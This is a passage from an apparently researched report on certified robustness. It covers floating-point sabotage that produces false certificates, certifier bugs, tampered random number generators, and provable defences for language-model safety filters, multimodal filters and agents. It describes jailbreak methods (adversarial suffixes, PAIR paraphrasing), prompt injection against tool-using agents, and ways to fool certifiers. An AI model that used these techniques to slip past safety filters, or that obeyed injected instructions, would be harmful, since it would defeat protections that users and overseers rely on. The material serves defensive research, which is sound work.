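| Dataset | Certified ℓ2 radius | Refuted certificates, naturally trained | Refuted certificates, sabotaged |
|---|---|---|---|
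| MNIST | 0.3 | 0 | 24 of 9,549 (0.25%) |
| Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) | 0.25 | 0 | 204 (2.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 0 | 370 (7.9%) |

The sabotage exploits the same rounding problem as the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, on a larger scale. In the MNIST network, Murray added one million to every value leaving the last hidden layer and made the output layer subtract its effect. With exact arithmetic the two steps cancel almost perfectly. But 32-bit numbers close to a million are 1/16 apart, so adding the million rounds away much of the fine detail, and subtracting it later can't restore that detail. The rounding error in the network's scores grew about a million times. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, so an ordinary test would not have raised suspicion.

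The certifier could not detect the sabotage either, because adding a constant doesn't affect a Lipschitz constant and the margins stayed almost the same. The unsabotaged network's certificates were correct because its rounding errors happened to be tiny, which the certifier never checked.

The risk from rounding therefore depends mainly on who supplied the weights. A developer who trained a network with standard methods has little reason to fear a false certificate at a normal radius in 32-bit arithmetic. Someone who downloads a network from a stranger, or a regulator who tests a company's product, can't rely on the same evidence, because the supplier may want the certificates to look better than they are. Even for networks trained in good faith, the evidence is limited, because Murray tested three fairly small ones and a search that finds no counterexample doesn't prove that none exists.

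### What the repairs cost

Jia and Rinard reject the fix of claiming a slightly smaller radius than the verifier proved, for example 0.09999 after a proof for 0.1, because nothing guarantees that the error is smaller than the reduction. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier with very large and very small numbers for which the error in the radius reached about 1,000.

Interval arithmetic, the method behind interval bound propagation, replaces the guess with a calculated limit. In three-digit arithmetic, one third becomes the range from 0.333 to 0.334. The program rounds the lower end down and the upper end up after every operation, and at the end it reports the lowest possible radius. When Jin and colleagues did this for their random linear classifiers, the attack's success rate fell to 0% in both settings.

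Among the leading tools in the 2026 verification competition, PyRAT uses this technique for its own calculations, but according to Murray, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. Their proofs therefore apply to an idealised network, though their competition results are still useful for comparing methods.

Quantisation, which restricts numbers to a fixed grid, can prevent the problem. Whole numbers have the same sum in any order, provided the computer can store every intermediate result. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting the network's weights and internal values to a grid coarse enough for the software to round away any error. Every implementation would then give the same answer, and a verifier could model it exactly. However, researchers know much less about training robust quantised networks.

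For randomised smoothing, it is enough to round every noisy pixel to a whole level before passing the image to the base classifier, as Voráček and Hein do. Rounding removes the telltale last digits. They also draw the whole levels directly, using random integers and a table of probabilities calculated to high precision, so the program never adds floating-point noise to a pixel. In their example with a single-number input, the certified radius fell from 1.26 to 0.6, below the 0.82 distance to the counterexample.

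With new noise for each image, the repair raised the time per CIFAR-10 image from 9.8 to 31.7 seconds and per ImageNet image from 8.7 to 129 seconds. Reusing the same noise for every image made the increase negligible. Reuse doesn't change each certificate's error rate, but the errors are no longer independent, so one unlucky batch of noise could make many certificates false at once. The repair suits images, whose pixel values are already whole numbers, but is more complicated for data that can take any value.

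### A limit on the network's rounding error

Using interval arithmetic in the certifier doesn't by itself account for rounding in the network. Lipschitz methods can't account for it by using a larger Lipschitz constant either, because two inputs can be as close together as the number format allows and still round to outputs that differ by a fixed amount. The running network therefore has no useful Lipschitz constant.

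Murray's solution keeps the constant of the exact network and separately limits how far rounding can move the scores. The calculation goes through the network layer by layer. Each layer magnifies the error it receives by at most roughly its spectral norm and adds some new rounding error of its own:

Dₗ = αₗDₗ₋₁ + βₗ

Here Dₗ is the largest possible error after layer l, αₗ is the magnification and βₗ is the new error. The limit has to hold for every input within the radius. The calculation also has to show that no number grows too large for the format. The certifier then requires

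lead − (Lipschitz constant × radius) − E₁ − E₂ > 0

where E₁ limits the rounding error in the lead at the original input and E₂ does the same for every altered input. Suppose the lead is 3.0, the constant times the radius is 1.5, and each error limit is 0.001. The result is 1.498, so the input gets its certificate. If sabotage makes both limits a million times larger, the check fails. Murray's certifier rejected all of the false certificates from the earlier experiments, and it issued none at the standard radii for the sabotaged networks.

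The drawback is that some unaltered inputs lose their certificates. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified, whether or not the classifier labelled them correctly. The last column uses tighter error limits, based on measurements from a second, 64-bit run of the network that a developer can do before deployment.

| Dataset | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | With 64-bit measurements |
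|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.7 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.7 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes (EMNIST-ByClass) | 86.2 | 85.0 | 85.7 |
| Particle physics data (HIGGS) | 82.9 | 76.8 | 81.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.1 | 18.9 | 33.0 |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 has little to do with the network, since the handwriting network with 62 classes has the same architecture and loses only about one percentage point. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input values, whereas the Lipschitz allowance grows with the radius. CIFAR-10 images have a typical ℓ2 length of about 29, which is over 200 times the radius of 0.141, compared with about 35 times the radius for the handwritten characters.

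Other ways of accounting for rounding can certify far fewer images. Murray compared the new certifier with ERAN, an existing verifier that includes rounding in its bounds. With ERAN in 32-bit mode, at most 0.02% of test images were both correctly classified and certified on four of the five image networks. Murray's method certified a useful number of images on all five.

Neither tool certified anything in 16-bit arithmetic, which developers often use to run large networks quickly. Murray's proofs also assume standard rounding rules. The usual TensorFlow software breaks one of these rules by replacing extremely small numbers with zero, so Murray ran the networks with other software and extended the theory to TensorFlow's behaviour only in an appendix. The theory needs further work to cover processors that combine several operations into one step or mix levels of precision.

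### Checking the certifier

Programming mistakes, like rounding, can make a program incorrect even when the theorem behind it is correct. Tobler and colleagues examined an earlier Lipschitz certifier and found two such mistakes that an attacker could exploit.

The first error was in the calculation of the Lipschitz constant. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next. The two changes cancel, so the network's true sensitivity hardly changed, but the certifier began computing constants that were far too small. It reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test digits were both correctly classified and robust at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the digits it had certified.

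The second mistake was in the final comparison. The program certified any input that gave all classes the same score, although such an input is on the boundary between classes and isn't robust at all. Tobler and colleagues could find inputs that gave every class a score of zero, and the program certified them at any radius they chose. These errors were far larger than most of the rounding errors above, and they came from short pieces of code that implemented a sound method.

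Their own certifier guards against such mistakes. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks whether a program always meets its written specification. The specification here is the definition of robustness. If the program certifies an input, the exact network gives the same answer for every input within the radius. Readers still have to trust Dafny and check that the specification means what they think it means, but they don't have to trust the several hundred steps in between.

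This certifier is slow to prepare because it uses exact fractions. Calculating the spectral norms of the CIFAR-10 network takes tens of hours. Murray's program takes 19.5 seconds because it does most of the calculation in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and tracks the rounding error.

However, no tool has proved the faster program correct. Murray verified the theory in Rocq, a proof-checking program, but the certifier itself is about 2,000 lines of Python. Murray checked it against the outputs of the Dafny version and audited the new parts by hand. The Python program does account for the network's rounding, which the machine-checked Dafny version ignores.

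AI may make it easier to close this gap. Tobler and colleagues estimate that formally verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. Murray developed both the Rocq proofs and the Python code with Claude Code and ChatGPT. Rocq checks every step of a proof regardless of who wrote it, so for the proofs Murray could concentrate on auditing the definitions, assumptions and theorem statements, but the Python code had no such check.

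A machine-checked program also covers only the networks in its specification, which for the Dafny certifier are simple ReLU networks. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) addresses the more general problem of proving a certifier's design sound for every network. Checking one architecture isn't enough, because the certifier may follow different steps on another.

### The quality of the random numbers

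Randomised smoothing's guarantee also holds only if the noise follows the bell curve in the theorem. Computers usually produce this noise by generating numbers that look random and then using a second routine to convert them to a bell curve. Voráček and Hein's repair replaces the conversion routine, but its proof still assumes that the generator works like a series of fair coin tosses.

*Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* examines attacks that tamper with the random number generator. If the noise clusters too closely around the input, for example, the base classifier receives easier images than it should, so the leading class gets too many votes and the certifier reports too large a radius. In the paper's experiments, tampering made smoothing overstate or understate robustness by a factor of up to 81.

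Crude tampering, such as replacing the bell curve with a different distribution, was fairly easy to detect. A subtler version, which changed only one bit in every 64 of the generator's output, passed the standard randomness tests of NIST, the US standards agency, at their default settings. Drawing more samples would not help, since they would all come from the same faulty source. The permitted error rate, α, covers only unlucky samples from correctly generated noise.

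This attack requires access to the developer's software or a component it relies on, so it is less likely than an altered image. There is a precedent in cryptography, where the US National Security Agency promoted a random number generator with a hidden weakness, and the generator became the default in a widely used security product. An auditor can reduce the risk by repeating the certification on a separate machine with an independently chosen generator.

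## What can be certified for language models?

Image certificates measure a change by the differences between pixel values, but a language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), which have no such numerical scale. The nearest equivalent of a norm is the number of tokens changed, often called the ℓ0 distance. This count is a poor guide to meaning, because adding the single token "not" can reverse what a sentence means, and a paraphrase can keep the meaning while replacing every word.

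The output also causes difficulty, because a language model can answer one question acceptably in thousands of ways. A proof that its reply never changes would be of little use even if it were possible, so researchers certify a yes-or-no property instead. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) consider three such properties for defending against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse.

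- A safety detector flags the prompt as harmful.
- The model's reply does not begin with a particular word that many automated attacks aim for.
- A judge, usually another program, rates the model's reply as safe.

Developers want safe replies, but Chen and colleagues expect these to be hard to certify in practice, so they certify a detector instead. Their proof covers the detector's classification of the prompt, but not the model's reply if the prompt gets through.

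### Erase-and-check

In 2023, automated jailbreaks often worked by adding odd-looking tokens to the end of a harmful request. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, a defence built around an existing safety filter. The developer chooses d, the maximum number of added tokens to defend against.

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
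2. Delete the last token and run the filter on what remains. Then delete the last two tokens, the last three, and so on up to d.
3. If the filter flags any of these versions, label the prompt harmful. Otherwise, label it safe.

Suppose d is 20 and an attacker adds 15 tokens to the end of a request that the filter would flag. One of the shortened versions is the original request, so the filter flags it. Erase-and-check is therefore guaranteed to flag any request that the filter flags on its own, even with up to d tokens added at the end. The guarantee doesn't cover paraphrases, because deleting tokens can't turn a paraphrase back into the original.

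This certificate avoids the spoofing problem of image certificates, because a "safe" label from erase-and-check rules out every attack of the stated form, even if the user doesn't know the original request.

The certified detection rate was 92% on 520 harmful prompts when the filter was Llama 2, an open language model from Meta. It was 100% on 120 harmful prompts when the filter was DistilBERT, a much smaller classifier trained for the task. These figures are the filters' detection rates on unaltered prompts, so they are the same for every d. A filter that flagged everything would also get 100%. DistilBERT was trained on other prompts from the same collection, so its rate could be lower for requests written in another style.

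A larger d requires more computation and causes more false alarms. The table gives the number of versions to check for a prompt of 100 tokens when d is 20.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

For scattered tokens, the average time per prompt with DistilBERT rose from 0.32 seconds when d was 2 to 28 seconds when d was 6. Every extra check also adds a chance of flagging a harmless prompt by mistake. If the filter wrongly flagged one version in a thousand, independently, 21 checks would cause false alarms on 2% of harmless prompts, and 1,811 checks would cause them on 84%. Real errors are less independent. In tests with d set to 20 and additions only at the end, erase-and-check labelled 97% of harmless prompts correctly with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

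Kumar and colleagues also tried checking a random 30% of the shortened versions. This detected more than 90% of attacked prompts in under 0.03 seconds each, but it gives no guarantee, because the sample may miss the version with only the attack text removed.

### SmoothLLM and its assumption

In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) used random noise against the same attacks. They had noticed that the added text usually stopped working when a few of its characters changed.

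1. Make several copies of the prompt and change a fixed percentage of the characters in each at random.
2. Get the model's reply to every copy, and have a judge program decide whether each reply is harmful.
3. Return a reply that agrees with the majority verdict.

The guarantee assumes k-instability, which means that the attack fails if at least k characters of the added text change and succeeds otherwise. Suppose a prompt has 168 characters, the attacker added 95 of them, and k is 8. Randomly replacing 10% of the characters in each copy of the prompt means 16 replacements, with an average of about nine in the added text. In about 78% of copies, at least eight of the replacements in the added text actually change a character. With ten copies, the chance that the attack fails on at least half of them is about 99%.

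If the added text is k-unstable, SmoothLLM returns a harmless reply with at least the calculated probability. This guarantee depends on a property of text that the attacker chooses, whereas the Gaussian smoothing theorem holds for every change within the radius.

SmoothLLM reduced one automated attack's success rate from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna, an open model. But it only halved the success rate of PAIR, which rewrites the request in ordinary language, on Vicuna and GPT-4. A fluent paraphrase has no fragile string of characters to disrupt, so the assumption gives no reason to expect protection. Adding noise by changing 5% of the characters also lowered Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 76.7% to 70.3%.

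Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. The attack success rate fell gradually as more characters changed, rather than dropping to zero at a particular k. The original assumption is too optimistic on this point because it treats attacks that sometimes still succeed as certain to fail, although Kumarappan and Mehrotra call it too conservative.

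Their replacement assumes only that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k characters have changed. In their example for Llama 2, k is 6 and ε is 5%, which they estimate by running known attacks. This assumption is more realistic, but it makes the certificate much less valuable, because a new attack may have a higher ε. The average can also mislead. A majority vote helps if every attack survives one time in twenty, but not if one attack in twenty always survives, and both would give a 5% success rate.

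Chen and colleagues ran a stronger attack with full knowledge of each defence. Four defences without randomness stopped at most 2% of harmful prompts. SmoothLLM still stopped 62% to 68%, but Chen and colleagues warn that its randomness may have hindered the attack's search without making the model robust. Athalye and colleagues had found the same problem in image defences in 2018.

### Guarantees that count tokens

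The smoothed detector of Chen and colleagues needs no assumption about the attack. It makes many noisy copies of a prompt, in which each token has probability β of being replaced by a blank mask or a random token. It flags the prompt if the share of copies that look harmful is above a threshold.

With masks, the proof is short. Suppose the attacker changes d tokens. The masks hide all d of them in a share β^d of the copies, and those copies look the same whether they came from the original prompt or the altered one. In the worst case, the detector flags none of the other copies of the altered prompt. If it flagged a share pA of the copies before the attack, the share afterwards is therefore at least

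pA − (1 − β^d)

Let β be one half and pA be 99%. After one changed token, the detector flags at least 49% of copies, which is not enough to guarantee a majority vote. After three changed tokens, it flags at least 11.5%, and after seven the formula gives no guarantee. Detectors of this kind therefore use a very low threshold. Replacing tokens with random ones gives a guarantee at least as strong for the same pA.

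The smoothed detector is guaranteed to keep flagging a certified prompt after any change to at most the certified number of tokens. That number averaged 2.02 for a detector built on GPT-4o, and 6.41 for one built on Llama-3-8B when the attacker could only fill a reserved space at the end. Paraphrases usually change far more than two tokens, so the certificate doesn't cover them.

Better mathematics can't remove this limit entirely. Chen and colleagues point out that 20 added tokens can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. A detector certified to keep its original classification would then be wrong, like the certified network that still output the old digit after someone had drawn a new one.

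*CluCERT* (2025) tries to enlarge the guarantee by filtering the prompt down to its core content and computing the radius on the filtered text. This radius applies to the original text only if there is also a limit on how much the filter's output can change when the original text changes.

### Images and text together

Some filters read a picture and its caption together, because the two can be harmless separately but hateful in combination. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certified models of this type against changes to the image only. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, May 2026) covered changes to the text and image at once. For a certified input, the filter will still answer "unsafe" if an attacker adds up to d tokens to the text and changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of up to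 ε.

Separate certificates for the image and the text would not prove that a classifier withstands an attack on both at once. An image attack alone might lower the share of votes for "unsafe" from 90% to 55%, and so might a text attack alone. Either attack would leave a majority for "unsafe", but the two combined might not. Hybrid smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the image and replaces tokens in the text, then finds the worst-case classifier under both kinds of noise together.

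Delattre and colleagues tested it on LLaVA-Guard, an open safety classifier, using a single H100 processor. They used memes whose picture and text LLaVA-Guard judged safe separately but unsafe together. The averages below are for 100 examples, chosen because at least one method could certify them.

| Smoothing | Average ℓ2 image radius | Average number of added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
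| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The averages in the last row do not hold at the same time, because the image radius of 3.76 allows for only one added token. With three added tokens and an image change of 0.5, certified accuracy was 38%. With five or more tokens, almost nothing was certifiable. These guarantees cover only additions at the end of the text, so they do not apply to a reworded caption. When the attacker could change any token, the average number of certified token changes fell to 0.33. Noise throughout the text also does damage by itself, as the filter then recognised only 32% of the unsafe examples, compared with 95% when only the added part was noisy.

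The filter labels an input "unsafe" if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies look unsafe, or about one in 22,000. This makes the certificates easier to obtain, because an attacker has to make almost every copy look safe. In a test attack within the certified limits, about 74% of copies looked safe on average, going by the paper's discussion of that figure, which differs from its definition. A majority vote would have let such inputs through, but the filter still flagged them. However, a harmless input also gets flagged if LLaVA-Guard makes a mistake on one copy in 22,000. The certified figures come only from unsafe examples, so they do not measure how often harmless inputs are flagged.

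Certifying one input took about 500 seconds. A faster version took 44 seconds and certified somewhat smaller changes.

### A language model that reads network traffic

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, July 2026) certifies detectors built on LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which have about 8 billion parameters each. Each detector describes a network connection in words and numbers, and the language model decides whether it is an attack. Li adds Gaussian noise to the numbers before they become text, so the ordinary smoothing theorem applies, with the language model as part of the base classifier.

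The noise affects only features that an attacker can set directly, such as packet sizes. Adding noise to every feature made the detector abstain on up to 68% of inputs, and restricting the noise reduced this to 8%. Training on noisy data mattered more, raising certified accuracy on two of the datasets from between 14% and 57% to between 68% and 100%.

The certificate guarantees that the detector's verdict stays the same if the attacker changes these features by less than the certified ℓ2 radius in total. One dataset has only 14 features, so converting the radius to ℓ∞ divides it by √14, or about 3.7, compared with 388 for a large photograph. On the two datasets, Li certified 55% to 100% of inputs against an ℓ∞ change of 0.05, where each feature ranges from 0 to 1. Each sample requires running the language model, so Li used only 200, which limits the radius to about 1.8σ.

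Paraphrasing is not a threat here because the detector writes the description itself. But some features are on/off flags, and switching one changes its value by 1. The median certified radius ranged from 0.45 to 0.96, depending on the noise level, so at least half of the certificates do not cover a single switched flag. The certificates also exclude timing patterns that an attacker can influence only indirectly.

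### Agents

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by reading email and sending replies. Its characteristic danger is prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions in text it was only supposed to read. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a September 2026 review, concludes that existing defences reduce this risk but do not solve the problem in general.

The strongest proofs for agents concern the software around the model, known as the harness, and involve no radius. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the harness labels every value by its origin, and the labels follow the data through each step. A machine-checked theorem shows, roughly, that untrusted data can't influence results that the rules reserve for trusted data. The theorem holds however the attacker words the untrusted text, so it covers paraphrases.

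A theorem of this kind could prove that an incoming email never affects who receives the agent's reply, but not that the agent's summary of the email is accurate, because the summary is supposed to depend on the email. Developers may also relax the rules to make an agent more useful, and according to the paper, such exceptions are hard to audit.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (November 2026) examines whether an agent leaks more than a reference agent that follows a plan fixed before it reads anything untrusted. For each of 25 example agents, it proves either that the agent leaks more or that it does not. One result is that a lock on the agent's abilities must be applied before the agent reads the first untrusted text. The method does not apply to agents whose model chooses every action as it goes, because they have no fixed plan to compare with.

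### How far the certificates reach

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, is much larger than the other models certified in these smoothing results. The certificate covers its verdict as a detector, with an average limit of about two tokens. Smoothing needs only a model's answers, so researchers could apply it to today's largest models without seeing their weights, but they would have to pay for hundreds or thousands of runs per prompt. The proof also gives no reason to expect a much larger limit, since a few words can change what a request means.

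The certificates for GPT-4o, LLaVA-Guard and the traffic detectors all come from academic experiments, which do not show whether any developer relies on such a certificate in a product.

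## Do certificates make developers overconfident?

Research papers on certificates normally state the norm, the radius and the test set, but a manager choosing a product may see only the words "certified robust". Cullen, Montague and colleagues argue that such words can create a false sense of security, and that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". Security theatre makes people feel safer without making them much safer.

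### The argument in steps

The argument has four premises:

- A certificate proves only that the answer stays the same within a stated perturbation set.
- Words such as "certified", "guarantee" and "defence" suggest that the model is safe in general.
- Some readers miss the difference.
- Those readers then drop other safeguards or stop improving the model.

The narrowness of the proof is a well-established technical fact. Attackers can, for example, make changes outside the perturbation set or obtain a spoofed certificate for a wrong answer. The other three premises are claims about people, which can't be settled mathematically. Cullen, Montague and colleagues support them with reasoning rather than experiments. They suggest, for instance, that a small organisation might satisfy its auditors simply by recording its certificates. A year earlier, Cullen, Liu and colleagues predicted that users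 would treat a certificate as a measure of the model's confidence, but they didn't test this on users either.

Even if all four premises are true, certificates might still improve security overall. Suppose a company's existing safeguards stop 50 of every 100 attacks, and a certified classifier would stop another 10. If the company then drops a safeguard that had stopped 20, the total falls from 50 to 40. If it drops one that had stopped 5, the total rises to 55. The harm therefore depends on how much protection developers give up.

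No published study seems to have measured whether robustness certificates make developers overconfident. The closest evidence comes from research on practitioners' beliefs, on how people read privacy guarantees, and on the effects of quality labels.

### What practitioners believe

Some practitioners were overconfident even without certificates. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations and found that most were not yet prepared for attacks on machine learning. Many security analysts expected common machine-learning libraries to be secure against such attacks already, but networks built with these libraries have no special resistance to adversarial examples.

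*Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) reports 15 interviews, in which nine participants believed they already used techniques that worked as defences. Eight mentioned a measure that could help against attacks on machine learning, but had often built it into their systems without connecting it with security. Interviews can't test whether these techniques worked, so some of the nine may have been right.

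A survey of 139 practitioners gives some indirect support to the idea that feeling safe leads to fewer safeguards. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) found that the number of defences in an organisation depended on its exposure to threats or on how likely it thought it was to become a target. But a certificate only makes some attacks fail, without making a company a less likely target, and the survey's correlation doesn't show how companies would respond to that.

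The people who deploy certificates may also not be the most inclined to question them. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among 12 professionals surveyed, concern about attacks was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. The p-values were 0.017 for security education and 0.035 for security work, compared with 0.101 and 0.056 for machine learning. This is very weak evidence, because the sample is small and neither security result meets the threshold of about 0.008 that a standard correction for the six tests would require.

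### How people read a mathematical guarantee

Differential privacy, which inspired the first proof of randomised smoothing, is a useful comparison because companies already describe it to the public. It adds random noise to data so that nobody can learn much about any one person. A number called ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. When ε is very large, the guarantee still holds but protects almost nothing, much like a certificate with a tiny radius.

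Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension*, ran four online experiments about an imaginary health app. They described two versions of differential privacy. In the weaker version, the company collects people's true answers and adds noise to the results. In the stronger one, each phone adds noise before sending its data, so the company never sees the true answers.

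When participants read definitions of the two versions, with the names of organisations that used them, they let the company's server use 54.0% of their answers under the weaker version and 49.7% under the stronger one. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the names, so reputation probably explains part of it. When the description explained whether the protection depended on trusting the company, people shared 58.7% of their answers under the stronger version and 52.6% under the weaker one.

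Participants also underestimated how hard the descriptions were to understand. In one experiment, only 13% rated their description as hard. In another, the researchers tested comprehension with questions, and the table shows the percentage of correct answers about the weaker version.

| Question about | Definition only | Consequences for trust explained |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker could learn | 19.3 | 87.2 |
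| What the company's employees could learn | 28.4 | 40.7 |
| The cost in accuracy | 27.3 | 14.0 |

"Unsure" was one of the possible answers, so an incorrect answer doesn't always mean misplaced trust. The explanation helped most with the attacker question, whose answer it nearly stated. It did not help with the question about loss of accuracy, which it didn't mention.

The guarantee reassured some people who showed no sign of understanding it. Of the 133 participants who agreed to share sensitive information, 82 gave the privacy protection as a reason, but only 28 of those 82 showed some understanding of how it worked. Of the 142 who refused, 47 said they distrusted the technique.

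Smart, Sood and Vaccaro (2022), in *Understanding Risks of Privacy Theater with Differential Privacy*, tested the false-confidence argument more directly. They asked 308 people to share which of 200 websites they had visited in the past year. Software would supposedly flip some of the yes-or-no answers at random before sending them. The strong setting would flip each answer with 49% probability, which hides almost everything. The weak setting would flip each with 1% probability, changing only about two of the 200 answers.

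Each participant read one of three explanations. The one from Uber did not state how strong the protection was. Another, adapted from Apple, gave ε as a number without explaining it. The researchers wrote the third, which gave the number of answers that would change. If vague guarantees mislead people into taking risks, participants in the weak setting should have shared more after reading Uber's explanation than after reading the researchers'.

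Smart and colleagues found no significant difference. About 76% of participants kept the decision they had made before reading about any protection, and most of the rest switched from yes to no. However, only 36% had been unwilling to share at the start, so a vague promise could have persuaded few people. A larger replication didn't support the prediction either.

Participants did overrate their understanding. In a related experiment with 365 people, most felt they had understood the explanation well but answered no more than one of four questions correctly. But people can also misunderstand a guarantee by trusting it too little, and this was a common mistake. Only 29% of participants in one experiment and 39% in the other realised that the researchers could not be certain which websites a person had visited.

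### What quality labels change

The closest experiment to a test of robustness certificates concerned financial advice. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much of it an adviser should invest. One group had an AI adviser and was told nothing about its quality. A second had an AI adviser that a well-known testing agency had certified, a third had one that had supposedly been mathematically proved to work correctly, and a fourth had a human adviser.

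| Adviser | Trust (1–5) | Felt understanding (1–5) | Mean investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified by an agency | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Among the three AI advisers, the proof did not increase trust. Chance could easily explain the differences in the amounts invested (p = 0.54), although the paper's subtitle suggests that verification may be decisive for investment. Participants had read that the proof gave formal guarantees of correct functioning, a much broader promise than any robustness certificate can support. If that promise didn't raise trust, the word "certified" alone may not either.

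The significant difference was in how well people felt they understood the adviser. Reading a few sentences about a proof made them more confident that they knew how the adviser worked and what its limits were. Tausch and colleagues did not test whether this confidence was justified, so it could reflect either useful learning or the kind of illusion that worries Cullen, Montague and colleagues. The money was also imaginary, and the experiment could have missed a small effect on behaviour.

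Tausch and colleagues also describe an older finding that fits the false-confidence argument better. In 1999, Houston and Taylor found that a seal vouching for an online shop's business and security practices also raised buyers' expectations of the products, which the seal did not cover. A buyer who takes a certificate of robustness to small pixel changes as evidence that a model is generally reliable would be making a similar mistake.

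Other labels have had mixed effects. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" made people see the technology as easier to use and more benevolent, but it didn't significantly change their judgements of specific scenarios. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reviews earlier research and finds that some labels increase trust and others do not.

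These experiments make it plausible that readers take a narrow assurance to cover more than it does, but they give much less support to the claim that readers then act less safely. Most participants were members of the public, and developers could be either more careful or more easily impressed by a proof.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give several hundred developers the same results for the same classifier, describing it to one group as "certified robust" and to another only by its radius and certified accuracy. They would then ask each developer which other safeguards to keep.

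### Does anyone rely on certificates yet?

The argument that certificates create false confidence is, for now, mainly a warning about the future, because developers don't appear to be using them yet. Jin and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they knew of no certified system in deployment. In 2025, Cullen, Montague and colleagues still described certification research projects as being at a low level of technology readiness. Neither group surveyed companies, so some may use certificates without publicising them.

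Many companies may also have little need for certificates. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that most companies should not start by making their models robust. The need depends on how likely and how frequent attacks are, and on how much accuracy a robust model would lose. A company that followed this advice would have ordinary security measures in place before it considered a certificate, so it would be less likely to treat the certificate as a substitute for them.

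Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that companies already use in products. According to Smart and colleagues, Apple at first did not publish the value of ε it used. Researchers who reverse-engineered the software found that it allowed much greater privacy loss than academics usually consider reasonable. One of the inventors of differential privacy has since called for a public register of the values companies choose. A seller of classifiers could similarly advertise a model as "certified" even if its certified radius were only 0.01.

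The law adds another source of confusion, because a compliance officer could misread both words in "certified robust". Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it does not prescribe a radius or a method of proof. In that article, robustness mainly means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, while adversarial examples come under cybersecurity. The Act also uses "certificate" for a document that an independent body issues after assessing a system against the legal requirements.

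Technical guidance is closer to the research. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 explains how to use formal methods, which include mathematical proofs, to assess the robustness of neural networks. The 2025 taxonomy of attacks and defences from NIST, the US standards agency, discusses randomised smoothing, formal verification and adversarial training, including how they reduce accuracy and require more computation. Neither document requires a certificate.

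### The case for certificates

A partial guarantee is still worth having because it rules out every attack inside the certified radius, so developers can concentrate on the attacks that remain. Almost any safeguard could make people complacent, and a company shouldn't abolish passwords just because they might make it careless about other security.

Research papers state which perturbations their certificates cover, and most of their current readers are specialists. A reader told that a classifier is robust to changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.5 has no good reason to expect protection against stickers placed on an object.

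Defences without certificates have arguably misled people more, since later attacks broke so many of them. Readers who put too much faith in a valid certificate can correct their mistake by checking what it covers, but those who trusted an uncertified defence's reported accuracy couldn't discover theirs until someone found a better attack.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee can improve security, but they argue that security theatre is highly likely because researchers present certificates as guarantees. They add that this could make people complacent and draw attention away from other protection. "Highly likely" is stronger than the evidence supports. They cite privacy studies by Xiong and colleagues and by Smart and colleagues as examples of relevant research, but Smart and colleagues found that vague promises had no significant effect on what people did.

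Their reply about specialists is stronger. They argue that technical users also need clear explanations of the limits, and that more people outside the field will encounter certificates as the technology spreads. Specialists do sometimes misdescribe guarantees, as Lin and colleagues did with their fast version of smoothing. Clearer wording would also take researchers very little effort, so they need not wait for proof that the current wording does harm.

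The effect of a certificate depends on what it replaces. A developer is probably better off adopting a certified model in place of an untested defence, but may be worse off if the model replaces human review of suspicious inputs. Cullen, Montague and colleagues do not address how certified models compare with uncertified defences.

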